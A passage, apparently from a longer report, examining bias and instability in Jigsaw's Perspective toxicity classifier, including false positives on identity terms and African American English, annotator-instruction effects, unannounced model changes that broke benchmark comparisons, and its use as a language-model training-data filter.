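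Borkan and colleagues then released 1.8 million real comments that raters had labelled for toxicity. For 450,000 of these, raters also marked which identities each comment mentioned. Raters could recognise references that a list of terms would miss, such as "same-sex marriage". Of the comments that mentioned gay or lesbian people, 28% were labelled toxic, compared with 8% of all comments.

Both versions of Perspective did worse on the real comments than on the templates, which used simple, clear sentences. The newer version improved roughly where Jigsaw had added examples. It did better than the older one on comments shorter than 100 characters, which had received most of the added examples, but the two versions differed much less when the researchers included longer comments. Even among the short comments, scores did not improve for comments about Black and Asian people, groups for which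 Jigsaw had added no examples.

### Counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and coded hate

Template tests of this kind check whether a classifier treats groups differently. *HateCheck* also tests whether it can distinguish hateful from harmless sentences that name the same group. Röttger and colleagues interviewed 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate, reviewed earlier research, and wrote short test sentences for 29 abilities that a hate speech detector should have. Many of the sentences form contrasting pairs, such as "I hate immigrants" and "I love immigrants". The final set has 3,728 sentences, and at least four of five annotators agreed with the intended label for each.

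For Perspective they used its separate score for attacks on identity, which is closer to hate speech than the toxicity score is. These are some of the results:

| Kind of sentence | Correct verdict | Share Perspective got right |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a group scum or pests | hateful | 98.6% |
| Demeans a group indirectly ("belong in a zoo") | hateful | 85.0% |
| Uses a slur as an insult | hateful | 66.0% |
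| Mentions a group neutrally | not hateful | 84.1% |
| Praises a group | not hateful | 54.0% |
| Uses a reclaimed slur | not hateful | 28.4% |
| Quotes hate speech in order to condemn it | not hateful | 15.6% |
| Negates a hateful statement ("No [identity] deserves to die") | not hateful | 3.8% |

Perspective was now right about most neutral mentions, though it still flagged nearly half of the compliments. It did worst on sentences that name a group and use violent or insulting words in order to reject the violence or insult. One of the people interviewed had already noticed that users who quoted someone to call them out "get picked up by the system". The table does not show how often Perspective made such mistakes on real forums, because the researchers wrote the sentences to be difficult for classifiers that rely on keywords.

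Another commercial product, SiftNinja, classified every neutral mention and every compliment correctly, but largely because it flagged very little. It caught no more than 10% of the explicitly hateful sentences. A test for false positives therefore needs toxic sentences as well as harmless ones, as Dixon and colleagues had recognised when they made half of their templates toxic.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited Perspective and four other commercial services, from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, with about five million queries. The services still often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech, and they over-flagged reclaimed slurs and replies to hate. All five also missed too much implicit hate, which conveys contempt without slurs and often without naming a group. One example from the test data ties a person's worth to the amount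 of melanin in their skin.

Perspective caught 85% of the indirect insults in *HateCheck*, which is consistent with this because those sentences name their target. A classifier that uses a group's name as a proxy for hate can catch "belong in a zoo" when the name is there, but will tend to miss the remark about melanin. Adding harmless sentences about Black people to its training data might stop it from flagging "I am a black woman", but would not teach it to recognise the melanin remark as racist. A website cannot solve both problems by changing its threshold either, because a higher threshold would flag fewer people who quote hate to condemn it but miss more coded hate.

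## How annotators' instructions changed the labels given to African American English

Perspective gave high scores to harmless sentences containing "gay" because of how the comments were chosen, though the crowd workers' labels were mostly right. For tweets in African American English (AAE), researchers questioned the labels themselves. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that AAE tweets were more likely to be labeled offensive in two widely used datasets. They also found that annotators called fewer AAE tweets offensive when the instructions mentioned the author's dialect or race.

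### The gap in the labels

Twitter profiles don't usually state a user's race, so Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. They used the same model that later researchers applied to C4. It was trained on tweets, so it should work better on them than it did on C4's web pages.

The Davidson dataset, published in 2017, has 24,783 tweets that crowd workers labeled "hate speech", "offensive" or "neither". The tweets came from a search for terms in a database of hate speech, so 77% were labeled "offensive". The Founta dataset of 2018 has about 100,000 tweets, 27% of them labeled "abusive". Tweets that were more likely to be in African American English (AAE) were more likely to have these labels, with correlations of 0.42 for "offensive" and 0.36 for "abusive". In the Davidson data, AAE barely correlated with "hate speech" (−0.06), so the annotators seem to have taken AAE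 as rude more than as hateful.

Classifiers trained on the two datasets learned the same association:

| Mistake | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson classifier calls a tweet offensive when annotators had not | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Founta classifier calls a tweet abusive when annotators had not | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The Davidson classifier's high false-positive rate on AAE tweets is not visible in its overall accuracy. It classified 94.3% of AAE tweets correctly, but only 87.5% of White-aligned ones. Accuracy on AAE was high because annotators had labeled nearly all the AAE tweets offensive, which left few that could be wrongly flagged. The classifier flagged 46.3% of those few, as the table shows. These errors can make up no more than 5.7% of all AAE tweets, which is the classifier's total error rate on them. The tweets without the "offensive" label were therefore at most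 about 12% of the AAE tweets, so annotators had labeled at least about 88% offensive.

The table also counts the classifier's label as correct whenever it matches the annotators' label, so it doesn't show errors where the annotators and the classifier both labeled a harmless AAE tweet offensive.

Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on two collections of more ordinary tweets. In one, the Davidson classifier gave AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for White-aligned tweets. In the other, users had reported their own race, and the averages were 20.0% for African American users and 13.5% for White users. That gap is smaller, probably because many African Americans don't tweet in AAE, but measuring it does not depend on the dialect model. Both comparisons assume that the average tweet is equally offensive in each group, an assumption Sap and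 colleagues acknowledge they did not test.

*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) reached the same conclusion with classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets. Davidson and Weber had helped build the Davidson dataset.

Perspective's toxicity scores showed the gap too. It scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%, although AAE speakers understand the second sentence as harmless. Its scores correlated with AAE at 0.31 in the Davidson data and 0.45 in the Founta data, but at only about 0.05 with AAE or African American authorship in random tweets from the other two collections. Perspective probably scored most everyday AAE tweets much like any others, but scored those with particular words far too high.

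### Telling annotators about the author

Sap and colleagues then tested whether different instructions would change the labels. They took 1,351 tweets from the two datasets, covering different dialects and toxicity categories, and had three separate groups of crowd workers label them. The 110 workers in the control group saw only the tweet. Another 143 also saw a program's estimate of its dialect, and 81 saw the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. About three-quarters of the workers were White. Five workers in each group judged each tweet, and these were their answers for the AAE tweets:

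| Answer | Control | Told the dialect | Told the likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could offend anyone: yes | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Could offend anyone: maybe | 25.1% | 22.7% | 28.4% |
| Offends me: yes | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |
| Offends me: maybe | 12.5% | 12.8% | 15.0% |

With "yes" scored as 1 and "maybe" as 0.5, the average for "could offend anyone" fell from 0.55 to 0.44 both among workers told the dialect and among those told the likely race. The average for "offends me" fell from 0.33 to 0.25 among workers told the likely race. It fell less among those told the dialect, and that drop could be due to chance.

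Besides identifying the author's dialect or race, the instructions told workers that a reclaimed slur and the suffix "-ass" are harmless in AAE or when Black people use them. Workers may simply have applied this rule, and the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of knowing the dialect or race. Some may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues warn, and might therefore have excused AAE tweets that were abusive. The experiment shows that instructions can change labels considerably, but because it had no independent judgment of which tweets were offensive, it cannot show how many of the changes were corrections.

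### Swear words and grammar

Classifiers might be reacting to the grammar of AAE or to words common in it. Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tried to separate the two. They trained new classifiers on the Davidson and Founta data and ran them on 50,000 tweets that the dialect model had rated at least 90% likely to be AAE. They substituted milder words, such as "butt" for "ass", in about 6,000 tweets with swear words and classified those tweets again.

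| Verdict | All 50,000 tweets | Tweets with swear words | Same tweets, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive (Davidson) | 28.5% | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Hate speech (Davidson) | 0.9% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Abusive (Founta) | 19.9% | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Hateful (Founta) | 5.4% | 27.9% | 5.5% |

Grammar made little difference to whether the Davidson classifier labeled a tweet offensive. Harris and colleagues searched 50,000 tweets for four groups of grammatical features, including "ain't" and the habitual "be" of "I be at the office by 7:30". The classifier labeled 25 to 29% of the tweets in each group offensive, about the same as for the full set.

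Swear words clearly matter, but the size of their effect is uncertain. When the researchers checked 50 reworded tweets by hand, only 78% had lost every swear word and kept their meaning, so some of the remaining flags may be due to swear words the program missed. Some of the flags that disappeared were arguably right, because changing "bitches" to "people" removes an insult to women that a moderator may well want to catch.

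No single word explains the whole pattern. Sap and colleagues recalculated their correlations repeatedly, leaving out tweets that contained a different word each time, and nearly all the correlations held. The exception was the Founta label "hateful", whose correlation with AAE fell from 0.14 to 0.05 when they left out tweets containing the reclaimed slur. Exempting that word might therefore remove most of the link with "hateful" but would leave the much stronger link with "abusive".

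The grammar test also could not detect a penalty that applied to all AAE tweets, because it compared them only with each other. Matched pairs avoid this problem. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote 20 short messages in both Standard American English and AAE, with the same content, and had 19 language models label them. Eighteen of the models labeled the AAE versions toxic more often, and the average difference across all 19 was about 9 percentage points. Twenty messages is a small sample, and these models may behave differently from the classifiers that Harris and colleagues trained. But the result suggests that grammar and spelling can make a message more likely to be labeled toxic, and that replacing crowd workers with language models will not solve the problem.

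### Who the annotators were

Most of the crowd workers who labelled the tweets were White, but *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) detected no difference between Black and White participants in how offensive they found AAE posts. The study asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts, five of them in AAE. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the AAE posts as slightly more racist (r = 0.09). Racist beliefs were much more strongly correlated with ratings of posts hostile to Black people, which participants with higher scores tended to find less offensive (r = −0.51).

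The same researchers also had 173 people rate 571 posts, some of which contained vulgar words. Conservative annotators rated the AAE posts as more offensive and more racist than other annotators did, and were especially likely to rate posts containing the reclaimed slur as racist.

Other research does find differences by race. *ModelCitizens* (2025) reports that non-Black annotators rated content targeting Black people as more toxic than Black annotators did. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) linked polarised labels to annotators' ethnicity in every dataset it tested except Sap's. Recruiting Black annotators is therefore sensible, but it may not be enough to correct the labels on AAE, particularly if members of a community disagree about reclaimed slurs, as *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) hypothesises. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) surveyed hate speech datasets and found that more than half did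 not report annotators' demographics, so nobody can check who labelled them.

### Recording opinions or applying a rule

Dataset creators can ask annotators for their own views or tell them to apply a rule. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the first approach *descriptive* and the second *prescriptive*. Descriptive labelling works like an opinion survey. It can show which posts people disagree about, or how acceptable users would find a moderation decision, but getting a representative picture takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators for each post. Prescriptive labelling suits a platform that wants a classifier to enforce its policy. It also lets outsiders read the guidelines and object to them.

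Agreement between annotators means different things under the two approaches. Researchers often measure it with kappa (κ), which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In descriptive labelling, a low κ may reflect differences of opinion, which the researcher wanted to find, or careless annotators, and κ cannot distinguish the two. In prescriptive labelling, a low κ suggests that annotators misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear. A high κ shows that annotators applied the rule consistently, but the rule can still be wrong. For example, reviewers who followed the faulty guideline on the oxycodone post would all have given it the same label.

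Röttger and colleagues tested the effect of instructions on 200 tweets from the Davidson dataset, all of which had split the original annotators two to one. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20:

| Instructions | Average agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

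Agreement was 74%, but a κ of 0.20 implies that chance alone would have produced about 67%. People who received the short definition disagreed about as much as those who gave their own opinions, and largely about the same tweets.

Incomplete instructions may partly explain the problems with AAE labels in the two datasets that Sap and colleagues studied. The Davidson annotators had a brief definition and an explanatory paragraph, which Röttger and colleagues consider neither clearly descriptive nor clearly prescriptive. They rate the Founta dataset as moderately prescriptive, with finer definitions but no comprehensive guidelines. Where the definitions gave no answer, annotators had to rely on their own sense of what is offensive, including their views of AAE. Dataset makers then typically keep only the majority label, so when three annotators disagree, the classifier is trained on the majority's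 opinion as though it were fact.

Keeping the individual votes does not necessarily solve this. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that 42.6% of the disagreement in HateXplain, another hate speech dataset, was about whether a post was hateful or offensive. A model trained on each annotator's votes was less confident about these cases than one trained on the majority label, but no more accurate.

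### One policy applied to 540,000 tweets

The largest manual labelling effort in hate speech research so far was prescriptive. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, used it to check how well Twitter had enforced its policy on hateful conduct. They proceeded as follows:

1. They drew 540,000 tweets from a complete record of one day, 21 September 2022, covering eight languages.
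2. They turned Twitter's policy into a codebook with three labels: "hate" for attacks on a protected group, "offensive" for abuse or profanity that does not target one, and "neutral" for the rest.
3. Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet, and the majority decided.
4. The first author hid four test tweets in each batch of 2,500. An annotator who missed one had to redo the whole batch.
5. The first author then reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful.
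6. Five months after the tweets appeared, the team checked which were still online.

The "offensive" label matters for AAE because under this codebook a swear word alone cannot make a tweet hateful. Even so, annotator agreement (κ) was only 0.50, ranging from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. In prescriptive labelling, agreement this low suggests that the codebook, or the way annotators applied it, left much to personal judgment. The first author's review made the "hate" labels more consistent but also made them depend heavily on one person's reading of the policy.

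Twitter barely enforced its written ban on hate speech. On average across the languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, and 80% of those were still online after five months. Twitter may not have removed all of the other 20%, because users also delete their own tweets. Account suspensions, which only Twitter can impose, removed 8.6% of the hateful tweets. After adjusting for other differences, Tonneau and colleagues estimated that hateful tweets disappeared at most about 3 percentage points more often than non-hateful ones. The difference was 29 points for scams and 17 for adult content. Violent hate was no more likely to disappear than other hate. Twitter changed owners during the five months, but Tonneau and colleagues attribute most of the result to the old moderation team, which stayed for about the first month.

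The team also used the labels to test classifiers, including Perspective and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a language model since superseded. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall, and GPT-5.1 achieved high recall only with very low precision. The false positives were mainly tweets that were offensive but not hateful, a distinction that human annotators also find difficult.

The best conventional classifiers were better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. Roughly one in 22 tweets in that group would be hateful, compared with one in 345 (0.29%) overall. Deleting the whole group would be absurd, but the group is a useful queue for reviewers. In a simulation, a moderation team of the size Twitter had reported would have prevented about a quarter of users' engagement with hateful tweets. Preventing 80% in all eight languages would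 have cost 7.9% of the company's annual revenue.

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that online hate persists because of how platforms spend their money, not because of technical limits. Their argument is convincing about finding hateful tweets, but the simulation treats a tweet as dealt with once it reaches reviewers, and a κ of 0.50 suggests that reviewers would often disagree about what to do with it. If the scores are too high for AAE, reviewers will also see a disproportionate number of harmless AAE tweets, and how they handle those will depend on their instructions.

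### What better instructions can repair

Detailed guidelines can bring labels closer to a written policy. If the policy permits reclaimed slurs, the guidelines can include that rule with examples, and annotators who dislike the words can still apply it. The result for the short definition suggests that a sentence or two will not be enough. Annotators will still have to use personal judgment on some posts, because no guidelines cover every post.

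Better instructions cannot correct a bad policy. If a platform bans all profanity, clearer instructions will only make annotators more consistent in labeling "I saw his ass yesterday" as a violation.

Instructions to annotators also cannot give a classifier information that only the annotators had. Workers who knew the author's likely race could consider it when judging a tweet, but a classifier like those Sap and colleagues trained receives only the text. If annotators excuse a slur from a Black author and condemn the same words from a White one, the classifier will be trained on identical tweets with opposite labels and will learn to score them somewhere in between. A platform could add an estimate of the author's dialect or race, but the estimate will sometimes be wrong, and a racist user could imitate AAE to get more lenient treatment.

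Finally, correct labels can't fix a skewed sample of tweets. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) warns that a model may learn a false link between AAE and abuse even from perfect labels. That would be the same fault Perspective had with the word "gay", and fixing it would require harmless examples of AAE rather than better instructions for annotators.

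## Perspective after launch: unannounced changes and use as a training-data filter

Jigsaw kept retraining Perspective after the 2018 repair, which was reasonable because slurs and coded language change. But according to Hartmann and colleagues, it published no log of the changes and gave users no way to stay on an older version. Meanwhile, AI developers had begun using the scores to decide which web pages a language model would learn from, a very different task from sorting comments.

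### The same sentences, scored twice

In 2020 Gehman and colleagues released RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences from the web with their Perspective scores. Researchers give a language model the first half of each sentence as a prompt and check whether its continuation is toxic. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the same text with Perspective in February 2023 for their paper *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). The number of prompts scoring above 0.5, the usual cut-off for "toxic", had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had changed from non-toxic to toxic.

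The largest score changes look like corrections. Perspective's score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and its score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11. The score for a prompt with a misspelled swear word rose from 0.21 to 0.91. Nobody has checked by hand whether the other changes were also improvements.

The fall in the number of high-scoring sentences probably overstates how much Perspective changed on ordinary text. Gehman and colleagues had picked 25,000 sentences because they scored 0.75 or more, and a group chosen that way will include many that the classifier had overrated. Almost any later version would score those lower. Still, only 5,228 of the sentences scored that high in 2023, so a website that removed everything in that range would have removed about a fifth as many of them as before, without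 changing its threshold.

Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the output of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark that ranks models on several measures, including toxicity. HELM's maintainers had scored each model's output only once, when they added the model. The benchmark was only about six months old, but after rescoring, 24 models changed places in the toxicity ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd, although its share of toxic output fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%. Only 13 models' own scores changed, so at least 11 models moved because other models' scores changed. One of these, text-davinci-002, dropped three places although its toxic share stayed at 10.1%. The models' scores were probably too close together to justify ranking them place by place.

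### How a repair breaks a comparison

Suppose a researcher has a new method, B, for making language models less toxic, and compares it with the published result for an older method, A. Write T_old and T_new for the toxicity that the old and new versions of Perspective measure. The difference the researcher reports is

T_new(B) − T_old(A) = [T_new(B) − T_new(A)] + [T_new(A) − T_old(A)].

The first bracket compares the two methods using the same version of Perspective. The second is the change in Perspective itself, which has nothing to do with either method and can be large. A method called UDDIA had a published toxicity of 33.2%, based on the most toxic of 25 continuations of each prompt. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text a few months after publication, they got 23.6%. A researcher who scored a new method at that point and compared it with the published figure could have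 reported an improvement of almost ten percentage points even if the new method was no better than UDDIA.

The retraining affected methods differently, so subtracting a fixed correction from old results would not solve this. Rescoring made UDDIA look worse and another method look better, relative to the rest.

With a version number next to each score, researchers could have seen that two results were not comparable. To make the results comparable, they would also have needed either access to the old version or the text that the older method had produced. Jigsaw announced some changes in an online group, but it told users there that it could not notify them of every update. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that explained the fall in UDDIA's score.

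They recommend that researchers publish their models' output with the date of scoring, and rescore older output before comparing it with anything new. Benchmark maintainers should keep a fixed set of sentences and rescore it whenever they add a model. If those scores have changed, they need to rescore every model's output. This takes little effort and detects changes even if the company announces nothing.

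Moderators want the newest version of Perspective because it is less likely to make mistakes such as flagging a football club, but a researcher repeating a measurement from 2020 needs the 2020 version, even with its mistakes. Jigsaw could have served both by keeping old versions available under version numbers.

### From comments to training data

Twenty-nine of the 241 papers surveyed by Hartmann and colleagues used Perspective to filter training data. A developer sends each document to Perspective, drops every document that scores above a chosen threshold, and trains a model on the rest. This is automatic removal, which Jigsaw had advised against even for comments.

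Web pages also differ from the comments on which Jigsaw trained the classifier, and most are longer. Hartmann and colleagues cite a finding that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit. Unless a developer split long pages into pieces, the filter would have kept or dropped each one based only on its opening paragraph.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI company, measured how such a filter affects a model. They trained versions of a model with 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on C4, the corpus that Google had already cleaned with a word list. One version was trained on all of C4, and the others on what remained after filtering at three thresholds. The "toxic output" column gives the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless prompt scored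 above 0.5 on Perspective. LAMBADA tests how well a model predicts a word from a long passage.

| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Toxic output | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 50.1% |
| Score above 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 48.5% |
| Score above 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 43.9% |
| Score above 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 34.9% |

The mildest filter seems worthwhile, since it cut toxic output by more than a third and lowered accuracy by less than two points. Tightening the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 lowered accuracy by another nine points but reduced toxic output by only three points. The resulting model did worse on LAMBADA than an unfiltered model less than a third its size, which scored 41.9%.

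These thresholds are far below the 0.7 to 0.9 that Welbl and colleagues recommend for moderation. In C4, 0.6% of documents scored 0.5 or more, but the strictest filter removed 78%. More than 99% of the documents it removed therefore scored below 0.5, the level at which researchers usually start to call a text toxic.

### Text about and by minorities

Welbl and colleagues tested whether filtering affected some groups more than others by comparing the models' *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. On Wikipedia sentences about actors, the unfiltered model had almost the same loss for women (3.414) as for men (3.412). Filtering raised the loss for both, but more for women. Among sentences about four ethnic groups in the United States, the unfiltered model was best at those about Hispanic Americans, and filtering raised the loss most for those. The unfiltered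 model was already worse at tweets in AAE than at White-aligned tweets (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering raised the loss more for the AAE tweets.

Loss can also hide harm. Welbl and colleagues proved this for a filter that works on a model's output, rejecting texts and making the model try again. If the filter accepts even the texts it is meant to reject with a small probability ε, it can raise the loss per token on a text of n tokens by at most

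−(1/n) ln ε.

If ε is one in 100 million and a text has 100 tokens, the limit is about 0.18. A filter that blocked nearly every text about female actors would therefore raise the loss on those texts by only about 5%, even though users would hardly ever see one. The proof does not cover filters on training data, but the researchers advise similar caution there. Although a large gap in loss is evidence of bias, a small gap does not rule it out.

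Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found related harm without filtering a pretraining corpus. They took OpenAI's already trained GPT-2 and applied several methods to make its output less toxic. All of the methods relied on comments that Jigsaw had released with toxicity labels. One method, DAPT, trains the model further on only the non-toxic comments. PPLM and GeDi steer the model away from toxic text during generation.

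The study measured perplexity, which rises with loss and is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. The table, calculated from the published values, shows the factor by which each treatment raised perplexity. Ideally, this factor would be large for toxic tweets and 1 for the rest.

| Method | Toxic, White-aligned | Harmless, White-aligned | Harmless, AAE | Harmless, naming a minority identity |
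|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPT | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| PPLM | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| GeDi | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

All three methods worsened GPT-2's performance on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim" at least as much as on toxic tweets. One would expect this when comments containing identity terms are more often labeled toxic. Some of the decline across all the tweets tested probably occurred because the methods learned from comments but were tested on tweets.

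The extra harm to AAE is small in this table, smaller than the paper's emphasis suggests, but it grew when Xu and colleagues made GeDi stronger. Untreated GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on White-aligned tweets, and the ratio rose to almost 400 at GeDi's strongest setting. Crowd workers also compared GeDi's continuations with those of untreated GPT-2, and preferred GeDi's for staying on topic only half as often when the prompt was in AAE.

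### Models that recognise less toxicity

A model trained on little abusive text may be bad at detecting abuse, which matters if a platform wants to use it for moderation. Welbl and colleagues found slight evidence of this. A toxicity classifier built on their unfiltered model had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.78, compared with 0.73 for the same classifier built on their most heavily filtered model.

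Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) examined the question more thoroughly in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, for which they trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. They took a version of C4 without the word-list filter and removed documents above various Perspective scores. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the *least* toxic documents. To test how well each model recognized toxic text, they trained it briefly on separate datasets of hateful and offensive text. All changes below are relative to a model trained on the full corpus.

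| Documents removed | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Score below 0.06 (inverse) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

At the strictest threshold, the model's recognition worsened mostly on hard cases. On the hardest round of DynaHate, a set of examples written to fool classifiers, its AUC fell from 84.2 to 75.6 (100 is perfect). On another dataset, it fell by less than one point.

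The fall in question answering is harder to interpret. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that it may only reflect a smaller corpus. Their quality filter is some evidence against this, because it removed more than half of C4 and the model still answered questions slightly better than it did without the filter. But that filter removed a different kind of text, and a fair control would remove the same amount of text at random. They also trained only one model for each setting, so the differences of a point or so could be due to chance.

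Filtering with the original word list removed 21% of the data and reduced toxic output by 25.6%. Perspective, at a threshold of 0.7, reduced toxic output by nearly as much while removing 14% of the data. It was the more efficient filter, as one would hope from a classifier that takes some account of context.

Longpre and colleagues conclude that developers should prioritise a model's ability to recognise toxicity and deal with toxic output after pretraining, when other methods are available. This makes sense for a model that will work as a moderator. Results from Welbl and colleagues lend some support to acting after pretraining more generally. When they left the training data unfiltered and used a separate classifier to choose among up to four attempts at each continuation, the chance of toxic output from harmless prompts fell from 44% to 5%, well below what their strictest training filter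 achieved. But an output filter protects only people who use the model through it, and anyone with a copy of the model can leave the filter out.

Welbl and colleagues found that 0.6% of C4 documents scored 0.5 or more, while Longpre and colleagues lost 24% of their data at the same threshold. Nobody can now fully explain the difference. Google's word list had already removed many offensive pages from C4. The 24% may also be a share of text rather than of documents, in which case long pages would count for more. The two teams may have prepared pages for scoring differently. Perspective may also have changed between the studies, but it had no public version number to check.

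### One tool as filter and grader

Both studies used Perspective to select the training data and then to measure toxic output. Welbl and colleagues had another toxicity classifier available as a filter, but they chose Perspective because it most closely matched the target of the automatic evaluation.

An invented example shows the problem with this. Suppose a model writes 1,000 texts, including 60 open insults, 30 coded insults and 20 harmless remarks about gay people. Perspective flags the open insults and the harmless remarks but misses the coded insults, so it counts 80 toxic texts when there are 90. The developer filters the training data with Perspective and trains a new model, which writes 15 open insults, 30 coded insults and 5 harmless remarks about gay people.

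Perspective now counts 20 toxic texts, down from 80, an improvement of 75%. The true number has fallen by half, from 90 to 45. Two kinds of error make the filter look better than it is. A quarter of the apparent improvement comes from harmless remarks that Perspective wrongly flagged as toxic and that the new model no longer produces. Perspective also missed coded insults in the training data, so the new model learned them, and Perspective misses them again in the final count.

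Hartmann and colleagues describe the same loop in classifiers. Researchers trained classifiers on Perspective's scores, then tested them against Perspective or against benchmarks it had labelled. A classifier that copied Perspective's mistakes would do well on such a test. Hartmann and colleagues base their argument on a reading of the literature and did not measure how much this inflated results across the field.

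The studies of filtered models avoided using Perspective to judge its own filtering only where they used another measure. Longpre and colleagues found that filtered models were worse at recognizing toxicity by testing them on datasets that had not been scored with Perspective. Welbl and colleagues asked people to rate their models' output. The ratings confirmed that the filtered models were less toxic, but also showed that after strong filtering, most of the texts with high Perspective scores were not toxic. For example, one model's text about learning the double bass and the bassoon scored 0.95.

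The base rate explains much of this. Each successful round of filtering makes toxic texts rarer, so a larger share of the remaining flags are wrong. Among texts that scored above 0.5, 4.1% of the unfiltered model's contained the word "gay", compared with 30.2% of the most heavily filtered model's. A developer who kept filtering to lower the score further would increasingly remove harmless text about gay people.

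Welbl and colleagues prompted their most filtered model with text in AAE and with White-aligned text. Perspective rated the output as toxic more often after the AAE prompts. Human raters found no clear difference, though they rated only 100 texts for each dialect. Their ratings were also not wholly independent of Perspective, because they worked from a lightly adapted version of Jigsaw's own instructions. If those instructions define toxicity badly, the raters and the classifier will make the same error.

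Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the same tool should not be used both to label training data and to evaluate the models trained on it. Using a second classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments would technically follow this rule, but that classifier would probably have learned many of the same mistakes.

### After 31 December 2026

Perspective's last day of service is 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. Jigsaw stopped accepting new users in February and is not offering help with moving to another service.

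From January, researchers will not be able to follow the advice to rescore old output before comparing it with new. They also won't be able to score a model built in 2027 with Perspective, or place it in a ranking based on Perspective scores. And nobody will be able to test how a single word changes the score by typing in a new pair of sentences, as the Vermont librarian did in 2017.

Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues used Perspective to score 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts, and published the scores as an archive. They had no version number to record, so they recorded the time of each query instead. Researchers can use the archive to compare older published scores with those from Perspective's final months, but only for the texts it covers. It contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, so some entries will become useless if the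 original posts disappear.

Even while the service was running, outside researchers could measure gaps in its scores between languages but could not trace their causes, because Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were. In one study cited by Hartmann and colleagues, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions, the annotation guidelines and its remaining data on scores. Doing so would take little effort and would make much of this work checkable again.

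Other services can also change their models. OpenAI's free moderation tool, for instance, is available under a name ending in "latest", and the model behind that name can change. Hartmann and colleagues recommend versioned models that researchers can download and keep. EleutherAI already does something similar with its widely used collection of language-model tests, requiring contributors to raise a test's version number whenever a change affects results.

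The faults found in Perspective don't show that it was worse than its competitors. Jigsaw published training data, descriptions of its models and its own tests for bias, and outsiders used these to find many of the faults. Critics have had less information for examining the systems of companies that published less.

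## Language models that read the policy

Jigsaw's crowd workers read instructions on what counts as toxic, but Perspective learned only from comments and the workers' ratings. A platform can give a language model the policy itself.

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* builds the prompt from an instruction, the policy and the item. The model returns a verdict, a probability and its reasoning. The sample prompt also includes the author's name, biography, country and number of followers, none of which Perspective received. Palla and colleagues call the method *policy-as-prompt*. An edit to the policy takes effect with the next post, without new labels or retraining.

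### OpenAI's procedure of 2023

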